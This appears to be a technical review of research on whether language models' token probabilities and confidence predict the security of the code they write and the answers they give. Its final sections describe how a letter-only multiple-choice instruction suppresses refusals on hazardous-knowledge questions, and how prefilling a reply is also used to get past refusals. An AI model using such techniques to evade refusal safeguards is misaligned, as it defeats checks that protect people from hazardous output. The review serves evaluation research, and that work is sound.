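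Melo and colleagues grant that log-likelihood is sensitive to patch length and may reflect size rather than security, but they kept it to capture the penalty on longer patches. Most of this penalty comes from the many ways to write a patch, so it doesn't show that a model is less likely to write secure code when that code needs more tokens. Suppose a model begins a bounds check 90% of the time and otherwise skips straight to the code that follows the check. If any particular 71-token version of the check has a further probability of $5^{-71}$, the text without a check is more than $10^{48}$ times as probable as the text with that exact check, even though the model includes a check nine times out of ten.

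### Greedy decoding would write neither version

As the previous section showed, greedy decoding produces a given text only if every token in it is the model's top choice at its position. It never compares whole texts. Melo and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that a model will produce the vulnerable version under greedy decoding if that version has the higher total probability. They make this claim to defend their reliance on log-likelihood, which they say determines what a model generates.

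The NumPy passage is a good test of the claim because the patch only moves a bounds check, so length does not affect the comparison. The vulnerable version was about 135 times as probable as the patched one, with log-likelihoods of −300.22 and −305.13. However, these correspond to probabilities of about $4 \times 10^{-131}$ and $3 \times 10^{-133}$, so sampling at temperature 1 would effectively never produce either version.

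The published figures are enough to show that greedy decoding wouldn't produce either text from the context in which the researchers scored it. At each position, the top token has the smallest negative log-probability of all possible next tokens, so its value can't exceed the entropy, which is the weighted average over all of them:

$$-\log \max_v p(v \mid x_{<i}) \;\le\; H_i$$

If every token in a passage were the top choice, the passage's average negative log-probability could therefore be no higher than its average entropy.

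| Version | Perplexity | Average negative log-probability | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 4.98 | 1.61 | 1.36 |
| Patched | 5.11 | 1.63 | 1.30 |

Both versions exceed the limit, so each contains at least one token that greedy decoding would not have picked.

The total scores also don't show the model's preference at the step that matters most for generation, where one version starts to handle the subarray and the other starts to check the bounds. The two versions are identical up to that point, and greedy decoding then depends only on which next token is most probable. The gap of 4.91 adds up the differences at that token and every later one, so the vulnerable version could have the higher total even if the model were more likely to start with the check. Comparing the probabilities where the versions diverge would take little extra compute, since the scoring pass already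 produces them.

### Do the scores carry over into generated code?

Melo and colleagues did not have the models generate code. They say that decoding method, temperature and prompt design interact with a model's probabilities in complicated ways, and that this deserves a separate study. They argue that systematic biases in probability still carry over into generation under standard decoding unless something counteracts them.

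This is true of the total probability of secure code when sampling from the model at temperature 1. But the study compared only one vulnerable text with one secure text per case, and the total can't be calculated from that comparison.

Studies in which models generate code report much lower rates of insecure code than 92%. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) found that about 30% of programs from five code models were insecure on the first attempt. The five models included CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, two of the model families in the paired comparison. Melo and colleagues cite earlier studies with rates of about 30%, 40% and over 50%, and describe their own 92% as evidence of a deeper problem. The tasks and model versions differ, so the lower rates don't refute the paired result, but they do show that 92% is not an estimate of how often code models write insecure code.

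The closest existing test of whether a model's scores predict what it generates used ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took 16,899 pairs of single-statement Java bugs and their fixes and scored both versions with the StarCoder2 models, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3. They then gave the models the code before each bug and sampled five continuations at a temperature of 0.8 to see whether any exactly matched the bug or the fix.

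One score, the probability of the least likely token in each version, favored the fix in 68% to 79% of pairs. But when the models generated code, their output matched the bug much more often than the fix. This was true of every model, whether or not the versions had appeared in the training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that a model can score the fix as more probable and still produce the bug when sampled.

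A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the least likely token does not determine the probability of a whole text, which makes it a poor predictor of exact matches. Log-likelihood would be the natural predictor, but the study did not include it among its seven measures. The scores also count every pair equally, while exact matches come mostly from the minority of pairs in which one version is probable enough to appear in five samples. The experiment shows that a score can favor correct code while the models still reproduce known bugs. It doesn't measure how often the models wrote correct code, because a continuation that matched neither version could have been correct or buggy.

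A model's scores partly reflect what code it has already seen, which is a problem for any comparison of this kind. Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched for each version in The Stack v2, a large collection of public code that made up some or all of the models' code training data. StarCoder2-7B gave the fix lower perplexity in 62% of pairs when only the fix was in the collection, 44% when only the bug was, and 57% when neither was. Melo and colleagues attribute their result to insecure patterns in training data, but they did not check which versions their models had seen. Their pairs come from public projects, and a vulnerable version that survived for years may have been copied into many other projects before the patch appeared.

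The paper appears to have no published replications or criticism. Replicating it should be feasible because its dataset and code are public, and Rui Melo's conference profile lists it both among the research papers and in the artifact evaluation track of ICST 2026, a software testing conference.

To test whether the scores predict behavior, researchers could cut each file just before the two versions diverge and have the model continue from there. About 100 samples per file would estimate the rate of secure continuations to within 10 percentage points. Researchers would need to sample at temperature 1, where the probabilities apply directly, and at the lower temperatures that coding tools use. They would also need one greedy continuation. Each continuation would have to pass the project's functional tests and then withstand an attack on the original vulnerability, because most secure continuations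 will differ from the official patch and exact matching would miss them. This testing would take the most work and would probably limit the experiment to a few hundred cases with working exploits.

The researchers could then check whether the gap in log-likelihood, the gap in perplexity or the probabilities at the point of divergence predict which files get secure continuations. If log-likelihood matters in the way Melo and colleagues suggest, files where the vulnerable version has the higher log-likelihood should get secure continuations less often, even among pairs of equal length. If the vulnerable version's higher log-likelihood mostly reflects the extra tokens in patches, that relationship should disappear after controlling for length.

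## Does a model's confidence in its own code show that the code is secure?

A model's confidence in its own code only weakly indicates that the code is secure. Across about 39,000 working programs, insecure code had higher generation uncertainty than secure code in 61% of random comparisons, where chance would give 50%. On one benchmark, the more confident programs were slightly more likely to be insecure. Having a model review the finished code worked better, even when the review was a single yes-or-no question.

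### Copilot's scores in 2021

The 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, could display a score next to each suggestion, and it offered the top-scoring one by default. A Copilot maintainer described the score as an aggregate of the probabilities of the suggestion's tokens. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) compared these scores with the security of the code. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a careless completion would introduce a particular weakness, and requested 25 suggestions for each. They checked the results by hand or with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses.

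In the 54 scenarios that covered common weaknesses in C and Python, the top-scoring suggestion was vulnerable 24 times (44.4%), compared with 44.0% of all 1,084 usable programs. Over all 89 scenarios, which also included variations on one database task and some hardware designs, 39% of top suggestions and 41% of all suggestions were vulnerable.

These percentages are not quite comparable, because scenarios with more usable suggestions count for more in the overall rate. In a fairer comparison based on the published counts, picking one suggestion at random in each of the 54 scenarios would give 24.7 vulnerable programs on average, and picking the top-scoring one gave 24. Such a count typically varies by about three in either direction by chance, so the study could have missed a modest benefit but probably not a large one.

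In these 54 scenarios, three vulnerable suggestions scored 0.92 to 0.96, while no safe suggestion scored above 0.91. The suggestion that scored 0.96 used newly requested memory without checking that the request had succeeded. All 24 usable suggestions for that scenario had the same flaw.

Another experiment suggests that Copilot's score reflects how well a suggestion fits the surrounding code, whether or not that code is secure. In a task that involved deleting a user's email address from a database, 6 of 25 suggestions were open to SQL injection. Pearce and colleagues then added an unrelated database function to the same file. When that function was safe, none of 18 suggestions was vulnerable, and when it was vulnerable, 17 of 18 were. Copilot's scores rose in both cases. More recently, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that every agent tested on C and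 C++ repositories wrote less secure code in an insecure context than in a secure one.

In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) repeated the Python part of the study with a newer version of Copilot. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. They couldn't compare confidence scores with security again, because Copilot no longer displayed the scores even with the relevant setting switched on.

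### Overconfidence on 100 security tasks

Siddiq and colleagues measured four kinds of confidence on 100 Python tasks, each designed to elicit a particular vulnerability. Three models, all well behind today's best, each wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures, 36,000 in total. The ranges below are from the paper's main calibration table and cover all six temperatures.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
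|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that were secure | 12–15% | 16–17% | 5–7% |
| Calibration error of token probabilities | 0.79–0.81 | 0.80–0.81 | not available |
| Calibration error of verbalized confidence | 0.46–0.48 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.41–0.42 |
| Calibration error of agreement across samples | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The very large errors for token probabilities follow almost automatically from how the study used the numbers. The same table shows that all of the error was overconfidence, so average confidence must have been between 0.91 and 0.98. A number that high has to be some kind of average per token, since the total probability of a whole program is usually tiny. The test therefore treats the predictability of a typical token as the probability that the program is secure, so any model that writes predictable code but rarely writes secure code will have a large error.

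Confidence scores can be far too high and still rank secure programs above insecure ones, as the first section explained. Siddiq and colleagues report no AUROC or other measure of ranking, so their results don't show whether programs were more secure when the model was more confident in them.

Calibration is a fairer test of verbalized confidence, since the model gives its number as a probability of security. However, part of the error comes from a mismatch between the question and the label. The prompt told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but the researchers counted code as secure only if it passed them. Only 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs passed, along with 54% of Gemini's and 14% of Qwen's. Discarding the programs that failed left most of the overconfidence in place. In a separate table, this step lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.25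 to 0.15 for Gemini and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Qwen.

The practical risk is also larger than the paper suggests. On average, 33.9% of all the programs GPT-4o-mini wrote were insecure and had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. The paper's discussion mistakenly treats this figure as the share of high-confidence programs that were insecure. That share would be about 70% even if all the secure programs, which made up only about 14% of the total, had high confidence.

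The exact values are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Qwen's error for verbalized confidence is 0.41 to 0.42 in the main table, but 0.24 to 0.25 on the same tasks in the table comparing confidence in security with confidence in functionality. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Both tables show overconfidence in all three models.

### Why agreement across samples looks perfect

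The zeros in the last row of the table are guaranteed by how confidence was calculated. For each task, the researchers ran the security tests on all 20 programs and used the share that passed as the confidence for every program. If 3 of 20 programs pass, each gets a confidence of 0.15, and exactly 15% of them are secure. Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge that this score can't distinguish between programs written for the same task. It also can't be used to warn a developer before the security tests are run, because calculating it requires the test results.

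It does show how much security depends on the task. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a secure program and 0 for an insecure one. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini's programs had a Brier score of 0.03 under this measure. Assigning every program a confidence of 12.2%, the overall secure rate, would have produced a score of 0.107. The task therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the variation in whether a program was secure.

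A low calibration error can mean little even without such a construction. In another condition, GPT-4o-mini listed possible vulnerabilities before stating its confidence, and its calibration error fell from 0.55 at temperature 0 to about 0.07 at higher temperatures. Its average stated confidence had dropped from about 0.70 to 0.15, which happened to be close to the share of programs that were secure. At temperature 1, its Brier score was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.107 it would have scored by always stating 12.2% confidence.

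### Confidence in patches to whole repositories

Siddiq and colleagues then tested the same models on 125 tasks from real software projects in four languages and found much worse calibration. These figures come from the table comparing the two settings, except for average confidence, which is calculated from the table's secure rate and overconfidence.

| Model | Setting | Calibration error | Secure | Average stated confidence |
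|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Single programs | 0.41 | 14.0% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Repositories | 0.70 | 16.4% | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Single programs | 0.16 | 16.8% | 0.24 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Repositories | 0.72 | 11.4% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Single programs | 0.24 | 6.2% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Repositories | 0.73 | 7.3% | 0.79 |

The share of secure outputs changed little, while stated confidence rose sharply. The paper attributes the worse calibration to failed builds and to the complexity of code spread across many files. In its breakdown, failed builds account for 45% to 82% of the increase in miscalibration, because a patch that doesn't compile can't count as secure.

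The tasks also differed. The model had to write a function from a description for the single programs, while for the repositories it received a description of a known vulnerability and had to write a patch. A model may state higher confidence in its code simply because the task presented that code as a security fix. To isolate the effect of repositories, the researchers would need to use the same kind of task in both settings.

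### Do insecure programs have higher uncertainty?

Rahman and colleagues tested the ranking directly. Twelve models, most of them open models with 1.5 to 33 billion parameters, each wrote six programs per task for 899 tasks. Of the 38,774 programs that passed their functional tests, 14,495 (37%) failed a security test.

Generation uncertainty ranked insecure programs above secure ones with an AUROC of 0.61. On CWEval, a benchmark that includes C and C++ as well as Python, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The study also tested two small models as agents that could use tools for up to ten steps. Their AUROC was 0.40, so the code they wrote more confidently was more often insecure, but this result comes from only 80 tasks.

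The type of weakness a task is likely to lead to predicted insecure code better than the model's uncertainty did, with an AUROC of 0.77. As in the Siddiq study, most of the variation was between tasks. The task explained 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, and the choice of model explained 6%.

Uncertainty was also poor at locating the flaw within a program. The vulnerable statement had the highest uncertainty in only 5% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random ordering. In one example, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote a calculator that passes the user's input to `eval`, a Python function that can run arbitrary code. The model's uncertainty peaked at a list of forbidden terms on line 5, while the dangerous call was on line 12.

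Uncertainty fails to flag insecure code partly because insecure code is often the model's usual answer. For 86% of insecure programs, all the other samples from the same model, task and temperature were insecure too. This figure is less extreme than it sounds, because the study drew three samples at each temperature, which left at most two others to compare with each program. Still, a developer who sampled again would usually get the same kind of flaw.

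Current agents also repeat their failures. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Sonnet-5.5 on 48 tasks, running five sessions per task. On six tasks, the agent wrote insecure code in all five sessions. The published rates imply that these six tasks account for 30 of the 32 sessions that didn't produce code that was both working and secure.

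### What the entropy bound proves

Rahman and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why confident code carries little information about security. Let $W$ be a stretch of a program, such as one statement, and $u$ everything before it, including the prompt. Let $S$ be 1 if the finished program is secure and 0 if it isn't. The bound is

$$I(S; W \mid u) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in W} H_i \,\middle|\, u\right]$$

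The left side is the mutual information between the stretch and the program's security. It measures how much reading $W$ improves a prediction of $S$, on average, for someone who already knows $u$ and how the model behaves after it. The right side is the expected total entropy of the token positions in $W$, at the model's sampling temperature. The bound holds because reading a text can't reduce uncertainty about something else by more than the uncertainty there was about the text itself.

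Suppose a model asked to store passwords writes an unsalted hash with probability 0.999 and a salted one with probability 0.001, and the rest of the statement is certain. The statement's entropy is about 0.008 nats, while the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides 0.693 nats of information. Reading the statement therefore barely helps predict which of the model's samples will be secure, since nearly all of them omit the salt.

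Rahman and colleagues conclude that no function of the model's token probabilities can detect confidently written flaws. This is a stronger claim than the bound supports, because the bound applies only when the preceding text is fixed. The bound would still hold if a model were confident on every task it solved securely and uncertain on all the others, and confidence would then identify every secure program. The weak ranking across tasks is therefore an experimental result that doesn't follow from the bound.

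The bound also doesn't prevent a security expert from spotting the missing salt. The expert knows what makes a stored password safe, so they can learn a great deal from the code without seeing the model's other answers.

### How often current models write insecure code

The newest models write secure code more often than the ones in the confidence studies, but the measured rates depend enormously on the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, appears in three studies from that autumn:

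| Study | Tasks | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 80 short tasks | 8% of working programs |
| *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* | 119 single functions | 13% of all programs |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | 450 tasks in real projects | 64% of all attempts |

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate among the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, at 6% of working programs. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* compares 32 models and finds that the newest in every family wrote secure, working code more often than their earliest predecessors. Still, 28% of the programs that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote worked but were insecure, because its ability to write working code had improved about as fast as its security. Nearly every model failed to remove line breaks from text before logging it, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

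The highest rate comes from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which based its tasks on 150 real vulnerabilities. Agents had to write a function, a file or a large part of a project from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and tried to exploit it. Six agents passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of tasks, but the highest score for code that was both working and secure was only 25.1%, by Claude Fable 5.

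Some of these failures involve requirements that an agent would have to infer. Agents wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts when the code needed memory checks, but in less than 1% when it had to withhold sensitive information. The specification didn't say which information was sensitive. A higher failure rate on such tasks doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse at writing a defense once it knows one is needed.

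More testing by the agent didn't necessarily make its code secure. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service for importing files, wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it would create any type of object named in an uploaded file. Within each model and type of task, secure attempts generally took about as many steps as insecure ones.

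These three studies compare the code that models write, but they don't test whether the newest models' token probabilities predict whether that code is secure. The AUROC figures above come mainly from smaller open models, whose uncertainty may behave differently from a frontier model's.

Wu and colleagues also added one sentence to the prompt asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked changed little. Two other models gained about 16 percentage points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1. The models that improved most could write many of the defenses they had left out when the prompt didn't mention security.

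### Scoring the code as a reviewer

Rahman and colleagues used a similar change of instruction to score finished code. They gave a model, which they call the auditor, the task and a program with its comments removed. One prompt told it to review the program for security vulnerabilities as an attacker would, and to output the code unchanged if nothing needed fixing. The other told it to review for readability and style. Under each prompt, they used teacher forcing to measure how likely the auditor was to copy each token of the original program, without letting it write a reply.

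For each token $x_i$, they calculated

$$d_i = \log p(x_i \mid \text{style review}, x_{<i}) - \log p(x_i \mid \text{security review}, x_{<i})$$

A positive value means that the auditor is less likely to keep the token when reviewing for security than for style. Subtracting the scores removes objections unrelated to security, such as an awkward variable name that the auditor would change in either review. In the calculator program, the auditor gave the code after `eval` a probability of 51% under the style review and less than 1% under the security review, so the difference is at least 3.9. Under the security review, the auditor instead predicted a call that parses the input more safely.

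This method can also detect missing code. If a program reads from an array without checking its bounds, the security reviewer is likely to start writing the check just before the read. This lowers the probability of the program's actual next token, so the score rises at that point.

The researchers set negative differences to zero, added up the positive ones within each statement, and used the highest statement total as the program's score. Adding up the whole program would have penalized long programs, because small random differences accumulate. Secure programs tend to be longer, so total log-likelihood has the same problem when comparing vulnerable code with its patch.

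Rahman and colleagues tested the scores on pools of programs, each written by one model for one task. They kept only pools with at least one secure and one insecure working program. Each method picked one program from each pool.

| Method | Picks that were secure |
|---|---|
| Security review minus style review, 32-billion-parameter auditor | 74.3% |
| Yes-or-no question, same auditor | 74.2% |
| Security review minus style review, by the model that wrote the code | 67.5% |
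| Lowest generation uncertainty | 64.7% |
| Fewest warnings from static analyzers | 55.7% |
| Random choice | 54.0% |

In the paper's breakdown by model, the figure for uncertainty is lower, at 60%, compared with 53% for random choice. On a smaller sample of 120 pools, uncertainty did no better than chance. It was more useful when the researchers hadn't already removed programs that failed their functional tests, because it helped avoid code that didn't work.

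The researchers asked the auditor a yes-or-no question, whether the program contained a vulnerability, using first-token evaluation. This worked just as well for choosing a program as the more elaborate method of comparing two reviews. But comparing reviews also helps locate the vulnerability, and it ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs.

Comparing 74% with 65% overstates the effect of the new question, because the auditor was often a stronger model than the one that wrote the code. The auditor, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, also wrote some of the programs, and its results on those give a cleaner comparison. It picked secure code in 72% of pools when it reviewed its own programs, compared with 64% when the choice was based on its generation uncertainty, although there were only 87 pools. For some small models, reviewing their own code worked worse than using uncertainty.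 The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, picked correctly 50% of the time by reviewing and 66% by uncertainty. The new question seems to help only if the model can recognize the flaws.

When a model writes a program, a high likelihood shows that the code is a typical answer to the user's request, and a typical answer can be insecure. The probability of a token such as `eval` changes when the same model is prompted to review the same program for security, because it is then the probability that a reviewer keeps the token rather than the probability that it comes next in an answer to the request.

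The review scores work best for comparing programs written for the same task, and even they are not probabilities that code is secure. Across tasks that involve verifying digital signatures, the score had an AUROC of 0.18, so it usually ranked secure programs as more suspicious than insecure ones. A fixed cutoff for accepting code would fail badly on those tasks. Choosing among samples also helps only if the model sometimes gets the task right. The 11 open models and 899 tasks make 9,889 combinations, but only 1,305 of them had both secure and insecure working programs in the main comparison. In most of the rest, the working programs were all secure or all insecure, so no method of choosing could have changed the result.

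## Does the answer option a model rates most likely match what it writes?

The option a model rates most likely often differs from the one it writes. When Llama 2 chat models answered opinion questions, the option whose letter had the highest probability differed from the option in the written answer 13% to 66% of the time, depending on the model's size. Even the written answer may not show how a model would respond without the options, because it may pick an answer to a multiple-choice question when it would usually refuse the same question asked without them.

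### How evaluators score the options

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to score a multiple-choice question from a model's probabilities. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator then records the letter with the highest probability as the next token, which is a form of first-token evaluation. In cloze scoring, the evaluator appends each answer to the question separately, without listing the other options, and compares the answers' log-likelihoods.

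Cloze scoring favors short answers because log-likelihood falls with every added token. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) gives two corrections. One divides the log-likelihood by the number of characters in the answer. The other subtracts the log-likelihood that the answer $a$ has without the question $q$:

$$s(a) = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a)$$

This stops an answer from ranking highest just because it is a common phrase. Both corrections can change which listed answer comes first, but neither measures how likely the model is to write any of them.

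Lettered scoring ignores every token except the letters. Suppose a model's reply to some question starts with these invented probabilities:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| I | 0.90 |
| Sure | 0.08 |
| C | 0.010 |
| A | 0.005 |
| B | 0.003 |
| D | 0.002 |

The evaluator records C as the model's answer, and rescaling the probabilities of the four answer letters to sum to one gives C 50%. But the model starts its reply with C in only 1% of samples. In 90% of samples it starts with "I", which could lead to "I can't help with that" or "I would choose A".

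Greedy decoding always picks the most probable first token, so the option letter rated most likely and the written answer can disagree only if that token isn't an option letter or if the rest of the reply points to a different answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

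On MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, the most probable first token was an option letter for 85.9% of questions with Qwen-2-7B but only 9.5% with Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing only the probabilities of the option letters still gave the Llama model an accuracy of 63.1%, although its most probable first token was the correct letter for only 6.4% of questions.

Checking whether the top token is a letter takes no extra computation. Cappelletti and colleagues instead made letters more likely by starting the model's reply with a fixed phrase that ended in "my answer is:". The share of valid letters rose to 99.3% for the Llama model, but only to 41.2% for Phi-4-14B. Attackers use the same technique to get past refusals, so a phrase that produces more valid letters may also remove the refusals that a safety evaluator needs to count.

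### Letters and written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared first-token evaluation with written answers for six chat models, three from Llama 2 and three from Mistral. The models answered 414 questions from US opinion surveys using greedy decoding, with each question's options shown in ten different orders. A separate model, trained on hand-labelled replies, identified the option chosen in each written answer with 99% accuracy.

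In the Llama 2 family, the option rated most likely differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Refusals were a large part of the mismatch. The survey questions listed "Refused" as an option, and the researchers counted its letter in the first-token results, but the models often refused in ordinary sentences instead. The smallest model refused up to 51.4% of the time, and the largest less than 10%. Even if every refusal by the smallest model caused a mismatch, about 15 percentage points of its mismatch rate would have another cause, such as answers that open with "Sure!" or "Based on the information provided".

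Stricter instructions to answer with a letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models, but showing the models an example of the format often increased it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest first-token probability of the answer options about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without an example. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

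The mismatch also appeared on MMLU, where the questions have correct answers:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

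Accuracy scores can be similar even when many individual answers differ. Mixtral's two scores are 0.4 points apart, but the letter and the text disagreed on 9% of questions. This may not matter much for a knowledge test, because the errors largely cancel out, but it matters more if the evaluator wants to know what the model will write in reply to a particular question.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether first-token or written answers are more stable when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as typos or a new order of options. It measured the spread of each model's answers in bits, where 0 means the same answer every time. When the order of options changed, the smallest Llama 2 model had a spread of 1.04 bits for first-token answers and 0.68 for written ones. For Google's Gemma 7B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56. Mistral 7B,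 which usually began its answer with a letter as instructed, had a spread of 0.52 for both.

A model that always refuses is perfectly stable, so stability is a weaker reason to prefer written answers than it may seem. The smallest Llama 2 model refused all 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios, so its written answers showed no bias towards any letter. But scoring by the most likely letter missed these refusals, because it recorded a choice of option for every question.

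### Newer models and the problem of reading text

First-token evaluation is still unreliable for some newer models. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families to simulate people's answers to political surveys. The study varied the order of the options and whether they had letters, then measured how well the answers agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 by first token, 0.53 when the first token was forced to be one of the options, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply.

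The difference between the two scores varies greatly between models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, scored eight open models on a set of cybersecurity questions, once by token probabilities and once by generated text. The median difference was only 2.8 percentage points, but Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by text, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probabilities and 85.9% by text. The researchers couldn't include GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the companies' interfaces didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

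A model can score low on generated text even when its answers are correct, because the software that extracts the answers can miss them. Berriche and colleagues applied different extraction rules to the same replies from one model, Primus-Merged, and got accuracies of 0.3% and 80.0%. The stricter rule rejected replies that gave the correct letter and then continued with an explanation. Evaluators who want to know what a model writes should measure its written answers, but they also have to check the extraction.

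### Hazardous questions with and without options

If the multiple-choice format itself changes how the model responds, reading the text more carefully doesn't help. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* using WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the options and reworded 830 questions that no longer made sense without them. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then answered every question in both forms.

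The researchers sampled ten open-form replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen at a temperature of 0.7, and searched them for phrases such as "I cannot". The published counts imply that Llama refused in 10.1% of replies and Qwen in 1.3%. For the multiple-choice form, they took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. This avoids the main flaw of comparing only the lettered options, which is that it cannot detect a refusal.

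A refusal was almost never the most likely response to a multiple-choice question. Llama nearly always chose a letter, even on questions it refused in at least six of ten open replies. It chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions it never refused, and there was no significant correlation between correct choices and refusals. A correct choice therefore showed that the model could pick out the hazardous fact, but it didn't help predict whether the model would refuse to state it.

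Besides listing the options, the multiple-choice prompt told the model to output only a letter. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers took 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. They kept the options in every prompt and varied the instructions. They used the probability of "I" as the first token as a sign of refusal, because "I" opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals in the open form and only 1.7% of its other replies.

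When the prompt listed the options but gave no instruction, "I" had a probability of about 0.5. Adding a sentence that described the task as multiple choice left it at 0.34 to 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Results were similar for three wordings of the instruction, and for Qwen. Most of the effect therefore comes from the instruction to reply with only a letter, and an evaluator who lists the options without it may still see refusals.

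### What happens inside the models

Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. A transformer processes text through a series of layers, and a method called the tuned lens estimates which next token the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. The table shows the layers in which the estimates changed.

| | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) |
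|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely, multiple-choice form | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| Start of a refusal becomes likely, open form | 11–25 | 16–35 |

The letter's probability rose sharply within a few layers, whether or not the model refused the question in open form. The refusal token's probability rose gradually, and only in the open form. Epifantsev and colleagues interpret this as a fast process of choosing an option that suppresses a slower process of refusing. But in both models the refusal token's probability started rising in earlier layers than the letter's did, so the letter can't have prevented refusal just by being chosen first. Something in the multiple-choice prompt must have affected refusal before the letter's probability started to rise.

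The second test used the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal activity on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. The researchers measured how closely the activity on each WMDP question matched this direction, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, the similarity at layer 11 was 0.11 to 0.12 without answer options and 0.035 to 0.038 with them. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34.

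The multiple-choice versions looked almost harmless by this measure. The open versions were about three times as similar to the refusal direction, but much closer to the harmless prompts than to the harmful ones. In Qwen, the similarities were close to zero in both forms, and Qwen had refused only 67 questions, so the researchers treat that result as merely suggestive.

In the third test, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the probabilities of the answer letters. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. In Llama, the correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to 0.64 or 0.65, while the probability of the refusal token, "I", rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen, the letter's probability was harder to reduce, and the refusal token's probability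 stayed near zero.

Epifantsev and colleagues call this causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the numbers have a simpler explanation. Token probabilities sum to one, so weakening the letters raises the probability of every other token. If the four letters together started with 97% of the probability, cutting each letter's weight to an eighth and changing nothing else would lower the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.64 and raise "I" from 0.0075 to 0.05, which are the changes the researchers observed.

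The control with random heads doesn't rule this out, because those heads weren't chosen for their effect on the letters. A better control would check whether unrelated first tokens, such as "The", rose by the same factor as "I". The intervention shows that the selected heads support the choice of a letter in Llama. The evidence that the letter-only instruction reduces refusal is much stronger, because it comes from changing the instruction directly and holds in both models.

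### Two effects that are easy to confuse

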